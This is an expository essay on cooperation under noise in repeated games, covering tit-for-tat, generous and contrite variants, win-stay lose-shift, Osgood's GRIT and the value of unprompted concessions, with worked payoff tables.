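# Unprompted concessions and tit-for-tat: how to start and keep cooperation when each side misreads the other

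## Starting to cooperate, answering in kind, and noise

Reciprocity and unilateral initiative are two ways for parties who distrust each other to come to cooperate. Under reciprocity, each side returns help for help and harm for harm. Under unilateral initiative, one side makes a concession that nobody asked for and waits to see whether the other will follow. Most of the thinking on the subject has been about rival states, but the same choice arises between colleagues and, more recently, between people and the AI systems they supervise. The choice gets harder when players can make a wrong move by mistake or misread a move. Game theorists call these errors noise.

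### The games

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual example of two accomplices in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. Keeping silent is cooperating with the other accomplice, and confessing is defecting. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation T of defecting alone is higher than the reward R of mutual cooperation, which is higher than the punishment P of mutual defection, which is higher than the "sucker" payoff S of cooperating alone.

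The donation game is the simplest case. Each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b larger than c. When both players face that choice at once, as *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) spells out, the result is a prisoner's dilemma with R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 1 a player's own payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
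| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player exactly 1 more in either column, because it avoids giving up 1 for the gift and doesn't affect what the other player gives. If both players reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. John Nash commented on their draft, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his comments with distinguishing a game with a known last round from one that may always continue. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game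 may always continue, defecting now can leave a player worse off later.

Suppose that another round follows each round with probability w, and that the other player copies the last move she saw. With the numbers above, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if 3w is less than 1, which means the chance of another round is below one third. In general the threshold is c/b. When w is above c/b, cooperation can sustain itself, but it is not guaranteed to arise. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, recalls the folk theorem, according to which a game repeated for long enough has equilibria at any feasible payoffs that give both players more than mutual defection. There are many such equilibria, and some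 are hardly better for the players than constant defection.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in what a lone defector gets. Suppose she got 1 rather than 3, because she values an advantage over her partner less than the partnership. Then a player's best response to cooperation is to cooperate (2 against 1), and her best response to defection is still to defect (0 against −1). Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate if she thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate. In a single prisoner's dilemma, no such belief gives her a reason to cooperate, because defecting gets her 1 more even if the other is certain to cooperate.

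In an assurance game, an unprompted concession may work just by changing what the other side expects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other side must also care about later rounds, or it will take the concession and give nothing back. Two sides may also both prefer mutual restraint while each believes that the other wants a one-sided advantage. Political psychologists call this a perceptual dilemma.

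### Answering in kind and going first

Tit-for-tat is the simplest form of reciprocity. A player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. The strategy became famous when it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter, describes it and related strategies with two numbers, written (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and always defecting is (0, 0). Generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q somewhat above zero, so the player forgives a fixed share of the other's defections. With q = 0.1, a value Axelrod suggested, the player forgives one defection in ten on average.

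A unilateral initiative is a cooperative move that a player makes while the other side is not cooperating and has promised nothing. Horowitz's Cold War essay *Unilateral Initiatives* distinguishes it from unilateral disarmament, in which one side dismantles its whole arsenal and trusts the other to do the same. An initiative is much smaller. It invites a response, but Horowitz considers it genuine only if the player doesn't demand one.

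Tit-for-tat players and players who favour unprompted concessions both cooperate on the first move. They differ once defection has set in. If two tit-for-tat players defect on the same move, each will keep copying the other's defection for as long as the game lasts. Such a run of mutual defection, which neither side's strategy will end, is a lock-in. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) write in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that tit-for-tat "does not initiate cooperation", and so it helps to keep the cycle going.

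Part of the confusion comes from the word "nice", which can refer to different habits. Axelrod used it for strategies that never defect first, which describes how a player behaves before anything has gone wrong. It can also mean letting a single defection pass, which tit-for-tat never does. (Axelrod did call tit-for-tat "forgiving", but he meant that it ignores defections before the latest one.) A third meaning is conceding during a lock-in, when the player faces a run of defections rather than one lapse in a good record.

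In the donation game, each of these acts lowers the player's payoff by 1 in that round, but the evidence for them differs. At the opening, the player has no record to go on. A player who forgives a lone defection has seen the other side cooperate for many rounds, which makes an accident plausible. A player who concedes in a lock-in has seen no recent sign of goodwill and must rely on a guess about why the defections continue.

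Generous tit-for-tat somewhat blurs the distinction between making an unprompted concession and answering in kind. A player with q = 0.1 who is stuck in mutual defection will cooperate, on average, once in ten rounds, which looks like an initiative to an observer. But the player cooperates at random, without announcing it, and does not necessarily follow up. Following up can decide whether cooperation lasts. Suppose that Ann and Ben are stuck in mutual defection and Ben plays tit-for-tat. If Ann cooperates once and then goes back to copying Ben, he will cooperate in the next round while she defects, and they will keep swapping places. If she instead cooperates a second time, despite his defection, both cooperate in that round and tit-for-tat keeps them cooperating.

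The best-known plan for deliberate initiatives of this kind came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One superpower would announce and carry out a series of small conciliatory steps, keep its power to retaliate throughout, and enlarge the steps as the other side reciprocated. Osgood called this policy "an arms race in reverse", a phrase from the book quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). He reasoned that every hostile move drew a hostile reply and confirmed each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman. In that atmosphere, he thought disarmament negotiations "seem futile", according to The Harvard Crimson's report on one of his talks, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). Because both sides were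 afraid and neither would trust an agreement, he believed one of them had to act without one. Two decades later, in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) still insisted that the steps should continue for a considerable time even if the other side did not respond.

Under GRIT, the size of later steps depends on what the other side does, and an attack still gets a response. Tit-for-tat also bases each side's actions on the other's, but a side using GRIT takes the next small step even if the other side hasn't answered the last one.

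### Noise

Everything so far assumes that players make the moves they intend and see each other's moves correctly. Noise is any difference between the move a player intended and the move the other player sees. Much of the literature defines it more narrowly. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mean random errors in implementing a choice, and Au and Nau, in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, measure the noise level as the probability that a player makes the opposite move to the one it chose.

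In misimplementation, or an error of execution, a player means to cooperate but defects by mistake, and knows it. In misperception, the player makes the intended move but the other side sees it wrongly, and neither knows. The two errors can have the same effect on the next round, which is perhaps why experimenters often treat them as one, but they differ in what the players can do about them. A player who knows she defected by accident can expect a defection in return and accept it without hitting back, a remedy that Wu and Axelrod call contrition. This remedy is unavailable after a misperception, because neither player knows of the error. Their records of the game now differ, and each sees the other's next defection as unprovoked.

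Van Lange and colleagues call an error negative noise when it leaves the partner worse off than the actor intended, and positive noise when it leaves the partner better off. They expect negative noise to do more damage among people, because people look harder for an explanation when an outcome hurts them and tend to blame the other person's character or intentions rather than circumstances. They give the example of the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time.

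A defection that passes for cooperation does no such immediate harm and may even stop a quarrel, but it weakens the penalty for defecting on purpose. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives a threshold for a related setting, in which people decide whom to help by reputation rather than by their own past dealings. If observers recognise a defection as such with probability q′, a cooperative norm can be stable without costly punishment only if q′b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers need to recognise just over a third of defections. Above that threshold, the best stable norms still yield the full b − c.

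Most formal models also assume that errors are random, with the same small probability in every round, but real misreadings are often biased in one direction. Osgood used the term "psycho-logic" for the habit of judging an act by who commits it. For example, people find it acceptable when their own side sends troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but outrageous when the enemy does the same. He recalled that in the 1960s many Americans could not believe that the Russians and the Chinese had fallen out, and suspected a communist trick.

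Random error and steady bias call for different treatment. Suppose that Ann cooperates a hundred times and Ben misreads one move in twenty at random. He records about ninety-five cooperations, and if he knows roughly how often he errs, he has good reason to attribute the other five moves to error. If he instead takes every concession for a trick, he records a hundred tricks. Further concessions will not correct him, and even a carefully measured average error rate would not reveal the bias.

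Even a single random error is enough to upset two tit-for-tat players. In the table below both have cooperated from the start, and in round 2 Ben misreads Ann's cooperation as defection. (The example assumes that he cannot tell her move from his own payoff, as he could if payoffs arrived at once and without error.)

| Round | Ann's move | Ben's move | What Ben sees Ann do | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
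|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | defect (misread) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | defect | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | defect | cooperate | defect | 3 | −1 |

In round 3 Ben defects in response to the defection he believes he saw, while Ann, who saw him cooperate, cooperates again. In round 4 she defects in response, just as he goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns defecting, a pattern Axelrod called an echo, and each averages 1 per round instead of the 2 they had been earning. This happens even though both are still following tit-for-tat and neither wanted a quarrel.

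The echo lasts until another error, which may make things worse. If Ben misreads Ann's cooperation again in round 5, both defect in round 6 and are locked into mutual defection. If Ann instead mistakes his defection in round 5 for cooperation, both cooperate again in round 6.

Ann could also have ended the echo herself. If she had cooperated despite Ben's defection in round 3, both would have cooperated in round 4. A generous tit-for-tat player does this at random some of the time, and a player who believes in initiatives does it on purpose, even after a long run of defections. But Ann cannot tell whether Ben misread her move, slipped, or was trying to exploit her. Cooperating anyway would restore cooperation after a misreading or a slip, but it would also reward an attempt to exploit her. When players misread each other's moves, is it better to initiate cooperation, answer in kind, or answer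 in kind generously?

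## What noise does to tit-for-tat, and how generosity repairs it

The effect of noise depends largely on how strongly each player reacts to the other. In the (p, q) notation of *Direct Reciprocity*, p is the probability that a player cooperates after seeing cooperation, and q is the probability that she cooperates after seeing defection. The difference p − q is her responsiveness. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, 0.7 for a player who always returns cooperation and forgives 30% of defections, and 0 for a player who ignores the other side's moves. A responsive player gives the other side a reason to cooperate, but also passes errors on from one round to the next.

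### How errors echo

Suppose that two players use the same p and q, and that in the long run each cooperates in a share s of the rounds. Each then sees cooperation in a share s of rounds and defection in the rest, so s must equal ps + q(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = q / (1 − p + q).

Noise changes the p and q in the formula. If a player makes the wrong move with probability e, she cooperates after seeing cooperation with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and after seeing defection with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. For tit-for-tat with e = 0.05, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so s is 0.05/0.10, or one half. With e = 0.001, s is 0.001/0.002, still one half. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, pointed out that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

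The half averages very different periods. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in the echo, where they take turns defecting. Each player's payoff therefore falls from R to the unweighted average of R, S, T and P (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*). With b = 3 and c = 1, it falls from 2 to 1.

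A lower error rate delays the damage. If each player errs in one round in twenty, the first error comes after about ten rounds on average. If each errs in one round in a thousand, it comes after about five hundred, so a pair who meet only fifty times will probably never notice the problem. Molander's result applies to relationships that are long compared with the average gap between errors.

The direction of the errors also matters. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the two kinds of error separate rates. Let ε₁ be the chance that a player fails to return cooperation, and ε₂ the chance that she fails to return a defection. The formula then gives s = ε₂/(ε₁ + ε₂), so only the ratio of the two rates matters. If players mistake cooperation for defection nine times as often as they mistake defection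 for cooperation, they cooperate in one round in ten, however rare both errors are. Two parties who distrust each other may well be biased in this direction, and if so, they will cooperate less than half the time.

Both players now forgive 30% of defections, again with e = 0.05. If they bungle their moves, p becomes 0.95 and q becomes 0.32, so they cooperate in 0.32/0.37 of rounds, or about 86%. If they misread each other, p becomes 0.965 and q becomes 0.335, so they cooperate in 0.335/0.37 of rounds, or about 91%. Misreadings do less harm because a generous player forgives 30% of the defections she only imagines and cooperates anyway, whereas every bungled attempt to cooperate is a defection. The average payoff per round is about 1.7 with bungled moves and 1.8 with misreadings, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat.

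Responsiveness explains the size of the gain. Noise of either kind multiplies responsiveness, p − q, by 1 − 2e, so at e = 0.05 tit-for-tat has an effective responsiveness of 0.9. One accidental defection then leads on average to 0.9 of a defection in the next round, 0.81 in the round after, and so on, for a total of ten including the first. If both players forgive 30% of defections, effective responsiveness falls to 0.63, and the same accident leads to an average total of 2.7.

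### How much generosity is safe

Forgiving 80% of defections would repair errors faster than forgiving 30%, but it can also make defecting more rewarding than cooperating. Suppose Ben always returns cooperation and forgives a share q of defections. Without noise, Ann earns b − c per round if she always cooperates and qb if she always defects. Ann therefore does better by always defecting when q is above 1 − c/b, which is 0.67 when b = 3 and c = 1.

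The same ceiling follows from a single move. When Ann cooperates once more, she pays c and raises the chance that Ben cooperates in the next round by p − q, which is worth (p − q)b to her. She has a reason to cooperate only if p − q is above c/b. (If the next round comes only with probability w, then w(p − q) must be above c/b. For tit-for-tat this is the threshold w > c/b from the game without noise.)

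Noise multiplies Ben's responsiveness by 1 − 2e, so he has less of it to give away. The ceiling on q falls to

1 − c / (b(1 − 2e)),

which at e = 0.05 is 1 − 1/2.7, or 0.63. Meanwhile more errors call for more forgiveness. The table shows both effects for pairs of identical players who sometimes bungle their moves, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Error rate | Cooperation with tit-for-tat | Cooperation if both forgive 10% | Cooperation if both forgive 30% | Forgiveness needed for 90% cooperation | Ceiling on forgiveness |
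|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 97% | 8% | 66% |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 86% | 44% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 77% | 100% | 58% |

The last two columns are equal, at about 62%, when the error rate is one in fifteen. Beyond that rate, two generous players cannot keep cooperation at 90% without making it profitable to defect against them. Misread moves leave more room, since at an error rate of 5%, forgiving 29% of the time is enough for 90% cooperation. Once the error rate passes one in three, not even tit-for-tat deters defection, because Ben's response to what Ann does is too unreliable to make cooperating worthwhile for her.

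For other prisoner's dilemmas the formula is slightly longer. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, Molander found it first, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund rediscovered it in 1992. Without noise, the most that a player can safely forgive is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The first expression deals with an opponent who defects once and then resumes cooperating. She gains T − R at once and, if Ben does not forgive her, loses R − S in the next round. The second deals with an opponent who always defects. She earns T when Ben forgives her and P when he doesn't, instead of R every round. In the donation game both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b. With the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the first is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so a player can safely forgive one defection in three.

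Below the ceiling, an opponent who cares about her own payoff does better to cooperate, and in that limited sense Molander was right to conclude that a player can be generous in this way without risk of exploitation. But Ben has no protection against an opponent who defects anyway. If he forgives 30% of defections, he loses an average of 0.3 per round to a constant defector for as long as he keeps forgiving, whereas a tit-for-tat player loses 1 once. To use the formula, Ben also needs some idea of what Ann loses and gains by cooperating, and parties who distrust each other often disagree about that.

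### Contrition

Generous players forgive at random, so they forgive deliberate defections as often as accidents. A player who knows she has just defected by accident can respond more precisely by using contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. In this strategy, each player has either good or bad standing. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives her bad standing unless she was provoked, meaning that she was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. A contrite player starts by cooperating and defects only when provoked.

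Boerlijst and colleagues follow what happens after a player defects by mistake. Suppose Ann does this, which puts her in bad standing. In the next round, Ben defects but stays in good standing because she provoked him. Ann cooperates in that round, since a player in bad standing has no right to retaliate, and this restores her good standing. In the third round both cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann earns 3 and then −1, while Ben earns −1 and then 3. Each therefore earns 2 over the first two rounds, instead of the 4 they would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

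Contrition also gives Ben a motive to punish, which he lacks under tit-for-tat. If both play tit-for-tat and Ann slips, then goes back to cooperating, Ben would do better to let it pass and earn 2 in every round than to start an echo in which his payoffs alternate between 3 and −1. Boerlijst and colleagues show that tit-for-tat is for this reason never evolutionarily stable, meaning that in a population of tit-for-tat players some other strategy does at least as well. In a contrite pair, Ben earns 3 instead of 2 by punishing Ann, and both return to 2 in the next round. As long as the only errors are rare slips and the chance of another round is below 1, nobody in a population of contrite players gains by departing from the rule.

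This works because both players agree on who is in bad standing, but they no longer agree after one misreads the other. In the table below, Ann and Ben both play contrite tit-for-tat, and in round 2 Ben mistakes Ann's cooperation for defection.

| Round | Ann's move | Ben's move | In bad standing, as Ann sees it | In bad standing, as Ben sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | nobody | Ann |
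| 3 | cooperate | defect | Ben | nobody |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | nobody | Ann |
| 5 | cooperate | defect | Ben | nobody |

Ben defects in round 3 because he believes that Ann has provoked him. Ann knows she did nothing wrong, so she takes his defection for an unprovoked attack and punishes him in round 4. Ben had considered the matter closed, so he sees her punishment as an unprovoked attack too. Each always believes their own standing is good and so has no reason to be contrite. As a result, they make the same moves as two tit-for-tat players caught in an echo.

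Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, found a way to repair slips without keeping track of standing. A player follows tit-for-tat until she notices a mistake of her own. She then does the opposite of the other player's last move until both have cooperated again, or until the other has defected twice in a row while she cooperated. If Ann slips against a partner with the same rule, she defects a second time, then cooperates twice, and the second time he cooperates too. This repair takes a round longer than contrition and loses more payoff, but Ann only has to judge her own conduct. She can also announce the whole rule in advance, because no opponent can use it to exploit her repeatedly. Yi and colleagues consider this an advantage over generous tit-for-tat in public policy, where random forgiveness is hard to defend.

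Yi and colleagues argue that their rule also copes with misreadings, because each player remembers only two rounds and the two records soon agree again. But a misreading still sets off the usual echo of retaliation, which continues after the records agree, until another error ends it. They acknowledge that their argument holds only if misreadings are much rarer than slips.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

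Another simple strategy repairs both kinds of error. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. The strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift because she repeats her move after one of the two higher payoffs (R or T) and changes it after one of the two lower ones (P or S).

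If Ann defects by mistake, both players see that their moves differed, and both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate in the round after. If instead Ben misreads Ann's cooperation as defection, he defects in the next round while she cooperates. Their moves now really differ, so both defect, and then both cooperate. A round of mutual defection works as a signal to start again, and the players can act on it without knowing who was at fault. But with b = 3 and c = 1, each such accident lowers the pair's combined payoff by 6, compared with 4 for a slip between contrite players.

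This way of repairing cooperation has two other drawbacks. Against someone who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round and loses 1 each time. Defection is also more tempting, because the penalty is only one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for stability as T + wP < R + wR. In a long donation game, this means b must be more than twice c, whereas tit-for-tat deters defection whenever b is above c. They also describe a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It too repairs both slips and misreadings. In a long donation game, it is stable if b is above 1.5c, and it cooperates with a constant defector only every third round.

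The repair also depends on the players moving at the same time. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied players who take turns, as people who exchange favours usually do. After one error, two win-stay, lose-shift players who take turns repeat a cycle of six moves instead of returning to steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat also does worse when players take turns, because an error leads straight to mutual defection instead of alternating defections. A player who cooperates unless the other has just exploited her can repair an error when they take turns but not when they move at the same time. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat is stable in both forms of the game, though again only against slips.

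Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) make the most general theoretical case for forgiveness in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They study populations in which players are very patient and errors are very rare. They prove that win-stay, lose-shift, once common enough, can resist any combination of rival strategies, and that no unforgiving strategy can, including the one in which a player answers a single defection by defecting forever. They add that experiments have found little support for win-stay, lose-shift in people, so their result may be a better guide to which strategies could last than to which ones people use.

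### Errors that only one side sees

Dal Bó and Pujals assume that both players see every move correctly, as do Yi and colleagues in their main results. A slip is then public. Ann and Ben may not know whether it was deliberate, but they agree that it happened, and each knows what the other will react to. When they can misread moves, each has a private record and cannot check it against the other's. Game theorists call this private monitoring.

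Players have less reason to retaliate when each keeps a private record of the moves. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, that misreadings are the only errors, and that Ben sees a defection after a long run of cooperation. Either he has misread Ann's move, or she misread his move one round earlier and is retaliating. Retaliating would start a cycle of retaliation in the first case and prolong one in the second, so he does better to cooperate. But if Ann can count on him to reason like this, she can occasionally defect on purpose, and he will assume he misread her move.

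Generous players have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the misreading rate is again 5% and Ben forgives 30% of defections. Ann earns about 1.81 per round if she does the same, but about 1.90 if she never retaliates, because she then starts no quarrels and Ben seldom does. Below the ceiling, the best reply to a generous player is therefore to cooperate unconditionally. If both players work this out, neither will punish defection, and the next one to defect will go unpunished. Yi and colleagues describe a similar drift in populations of tit-for-tat players, where unconditional cooperators gradually take over until defectors can move in.

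One solution is to forgive exactly as much as the ceiling allows. If Ben forgives 63% of defections, then each time Ann cooperates she gives up 1 and gets back 1 on average through his next move. She earns the same whatever she does, so she doesn't need to guess what he saw. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers. If both players use one, neither can gain by switching strategies, even though their records differ. Economists call this kind of equilibrium belief-free and have used the idea to show that cooperation can survive private misreadings, at least when these are rare. In the example, two such players would cooperate in about 97% of rounds.

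This equilibrium is delicate. Ann does equally well if she keeps her strategy or abandons it, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that if both players switch, they will probably end up out of equilibrium. Ben also has to know the error rate. If he forgives 63% of the time because he thinks he misreads one move in twenty, but he actually misreads one in ten, he is above the ceiling of 58%, and Ann does better by defecting.

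## When an unprompted concession pays

Most remedies for noise repair a single lapse between players who have been cooperating. A concession during a lock-in may benefit the player who makes it if the other side responds to cooperation with cooperation, or if the concession improves the other side's opinion of that player. Misreading weakens each effect in a different way.

### One concession or two

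Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, make no errors, and are stuck in mutual defection, so each earns 0 per round (again with b = 3 and c = 1). The table shows what happens if Ann cooperates once, or twice in a row, and then goes back to copying Ben.

| Round | Ann's and Ben's moves after one concession | Ann's total so far | Ann's and Ben's moves after two concessions | Ann's total so far |
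|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate, defect | −1 | cooperate, defect | −1 |
| 2 | defect, cooperate | 2 | cooperate, cooperate | 1 |
| 3 | cooperate, defect | 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 3 |
| 4 | defect, cooperate | 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 5 |
| 5 | cooperate, defect | 3 | cooperate, cooperate | 7 |
| 6 | defect, cooperate | 6 | cooperate, cooperate | 9 |

A single concession turns the lock-in into an echo. Both players do better in the echo than in the lock-in, but their payoff per round is only half what they get from the cooperation that follows two concessions.

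One concession is not enough because the players move at the same time. Ann's move in round 1 affects Ben's move in round 2, which affects hers in round 3. Ben's move in round 1 likewise affects Ann's in round 2, which affects his in round 3. The game therefore has two separate threads of replies, and in a lock-in both consist of defections. Ann's first concession switches one thread to cooperation, and her second switches the other. If the players took turns, there would be only one thread, and a single concession would be enough.

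The second concession is probably harder to make, because Ann has just watched Ben defect while she cooperated. But he chose that move before he saw hers, so she can't infer from it how he will respond to her cooperation.

The second move can also follow an accident. Yi and colleagues found that players who use their rule can escape mutual defection when one cooperates by mistake. After her own mistake, the rule has her do the opposite of the other player's last move, so she answers his defection by cooperating again, which frees the second thread.

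Ann loses 1 at the start and gains only later, so conceding is worthwhile only if the game lasts long enough. If each round is followed by another with probability w, one concession is worth (wb − c)/(1 − w²) to her and two are worth (wb − c)/(1 − w). Both are positive when w is above c/b, which is also the threshold for it to be worthwhile to keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat player.

### The value of one extra cooperative move

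Few real partners copy every move exactly, so a more general calculation has to allow for weaker responses. Let r₁ be Ann's responsiveness and r₂ be Ben's, and suppose that Ann cooperates once when she would otherwise have defected. This costs her c. It raises the chance that Ben cooperates in the next round by r₂, which is worth br₂ to her. His extra cooperation in turn makes her more likely to cooperate in the round after, by r₁r₂ in all. That further move costs her and earns her r₁r₂ times as much as the first one did, the next (r₁r₂)² times as much, and so on. Over a long game, the total is

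(br₂ − c)(1 + r₁r₂ + (r₁r₂)² + …) = (br₂ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂).

The same 1 − r₁r₂ appears in *Direct Reciprocity*'s formula for how often two players with different strategies cooperate in the long run.

As long as r₁r₂ is below 1, Ann gains from the concession if r₂ is above c/b. The generosity ceiling rests on the same condition, so if Ben responds strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for Ann, a concession is worthwhile for her too. The number of rounds they have already spent defecting makes no difference, because these players react only to the last move.

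Misreading lowers r₂. Let A be the chance that Ben mistakes a concession for a hostile act, and B the chance that he mistakes a hostile act for a concession. Ben sees cooperation with probability 1 − A if Ann concedes and B if she defects. Her choice therefore changes the probability that he sees cooperation by only 1 − A − B, and his effective responsiveness is his underlying responsiveness multiplied by that amount.

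The table applies this to a case where Ben's underlying responsiveness is 0.9, r₁ = 0.8, b = 3 and c = 1. The last column gives Ben's gain from Ann's concession, (b − cr₂)/(1 − r₁r₂).

| A | B | Ben's effective responsiveness | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +6.1 | +7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.72 | +2.7 | +5.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.24 | +3.5 |

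Misreading removes most of the concession's value well before conceding becomes a mistake. With B at 0.1, Ann breaks even when Ben misreads about 53% of concessions.

A and B reduce the value of a concession equally. If Ben often takes Ann's hostile acts for friendly ones, she gets much of the credit without conceding, so a real concession adds less. If A and B add up to more than 1, Ben is less likely to cooperate after a concession than after a defection, so Ann should not make one.

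Ann's own misreadings lower r₁, which does not appear in the threshold. In the third row of the table, a concession is worth 0.62 to her if she ignores Ben's replies altogether (r₁ = 0) and 1.35 if she copies them exactly (r₁ = 1). Whether she gains from conceding therefore depends on Ben's errors, and hers mostly affect the size of the gain. But her errors can also make her underestimate Ben's responsiveness. Suppose his effective responsiveness is 0.54 and she estimates it by watching how his moves follow hers. If she misreads him as often as he misreads her, she will measure 0.54 × 0.6, or about 0.32. This is just below the threshold of one third, so she will wrongly conclude that conceding isn't worthwhile.

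Ann may not know whether Ben responds at all. If he always defects, she loses 1 by conceding. Without misreading, conceding is still worth trying if she thinks there is at least a 14% chance that he is the responsive player in the table. With A = 0.3 and B = 0.1, the chance must be at least about 48%. So misreading matters most when Ann is unsure of Ben, which is likely after a long quarrel.

In every row, Ben also gains more from the concession than Ann does. *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example that uses the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. One player forgives 30% of defections and the other forgives 10%. Both are equally responsive, but the more forgiving player averages 1.94 points per round and the other 2.57. The difference may not matter to colleagues, but it could deter rivals from conceding if each cares about staying ahead.

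The formula assumes that costs and benefits are additive, as in the donation game, that each player reacts to the last move with fixed probabilities, and that errors are independent. It also assumes a long game. If the game may end, the value becomes (wbr₂ − c)/(1 − w²r₁r₂), and the threshold for r₂ rises to c/(wb). The stakes must also be small and recur often, because the formula gives an average, and an average gain of 1.1 is of little use to a player whom one misread concession could ruin. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that Ben is as responsive in a lock-in as in better times. If he pays less attention to Ann's moves after years of hostility, r₂ must be his current responsiveness.

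### How noise wears away the gain

When tit-for-tat players make errors, their starting point matters less over time. If each player errs with probability e, effective responsiveness is 1 − 2e, and the difference between starting in mutual cooperation and starting in mutual defection is multiplied by that factor each round. At e = 0.05, half of the difference is gone after about seven rounds and nearly nine tenths after twenty.

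The whole benefit of moving the pair from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is therefore limited. Each player gains b − c in the first round, (b − c)(1 − 2e) in the second, and so on, for a total of

(b − c) / 2e.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this comes to 100 at an error rate of 1%, 20 at 5% and 10 at 10%. An unprompted concession is most valuable when errors are rare, because the errors that would undo the resulting cooperation would also eventually have interrupted the lock-in.

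Generosity achieves part of the same result without a deliberate concession. If both players forgive 30% of defections and e is 0.05, they leave a lock-in fairly quickly on their own, so starting them in mutual cooperation is worth only 5.4 to each, compared with 20 for a tit-for-tat pair. A single extra cooperative move is worth about 1.5 to the player who makes it, compared with 8.9 between tit-for-tat players. Because she would have cooperated about a third of the time anyway, deciding to do so adds only about 1. If Ben forgives up to the ceiling, r₂ equals c/b and an extra concession is worth nothing.

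A lasting change of strategy can also gain more than a single concession. Suppose the noise rate is the same, Ben keeps playing tit-for-tat, and only Ann begins to forgive 30% of defections. Her average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.53 per round, so in about forty rounds she gains more than the 20 a fresh start would have gained her. If Ben really is playing tit-for-tat, Ann may do better in a long, noisy relationship by forgiving more often than by making one large concession.

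### Concessions as evidence of motives

So far Ben has reacted to Ann's moves without asking why she makes them. If he does ask, a concession may change his opinion of her. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known model of this process. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his model, a trustworthy player has the preferences of the assurance game, and an untrustworthy player has those of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

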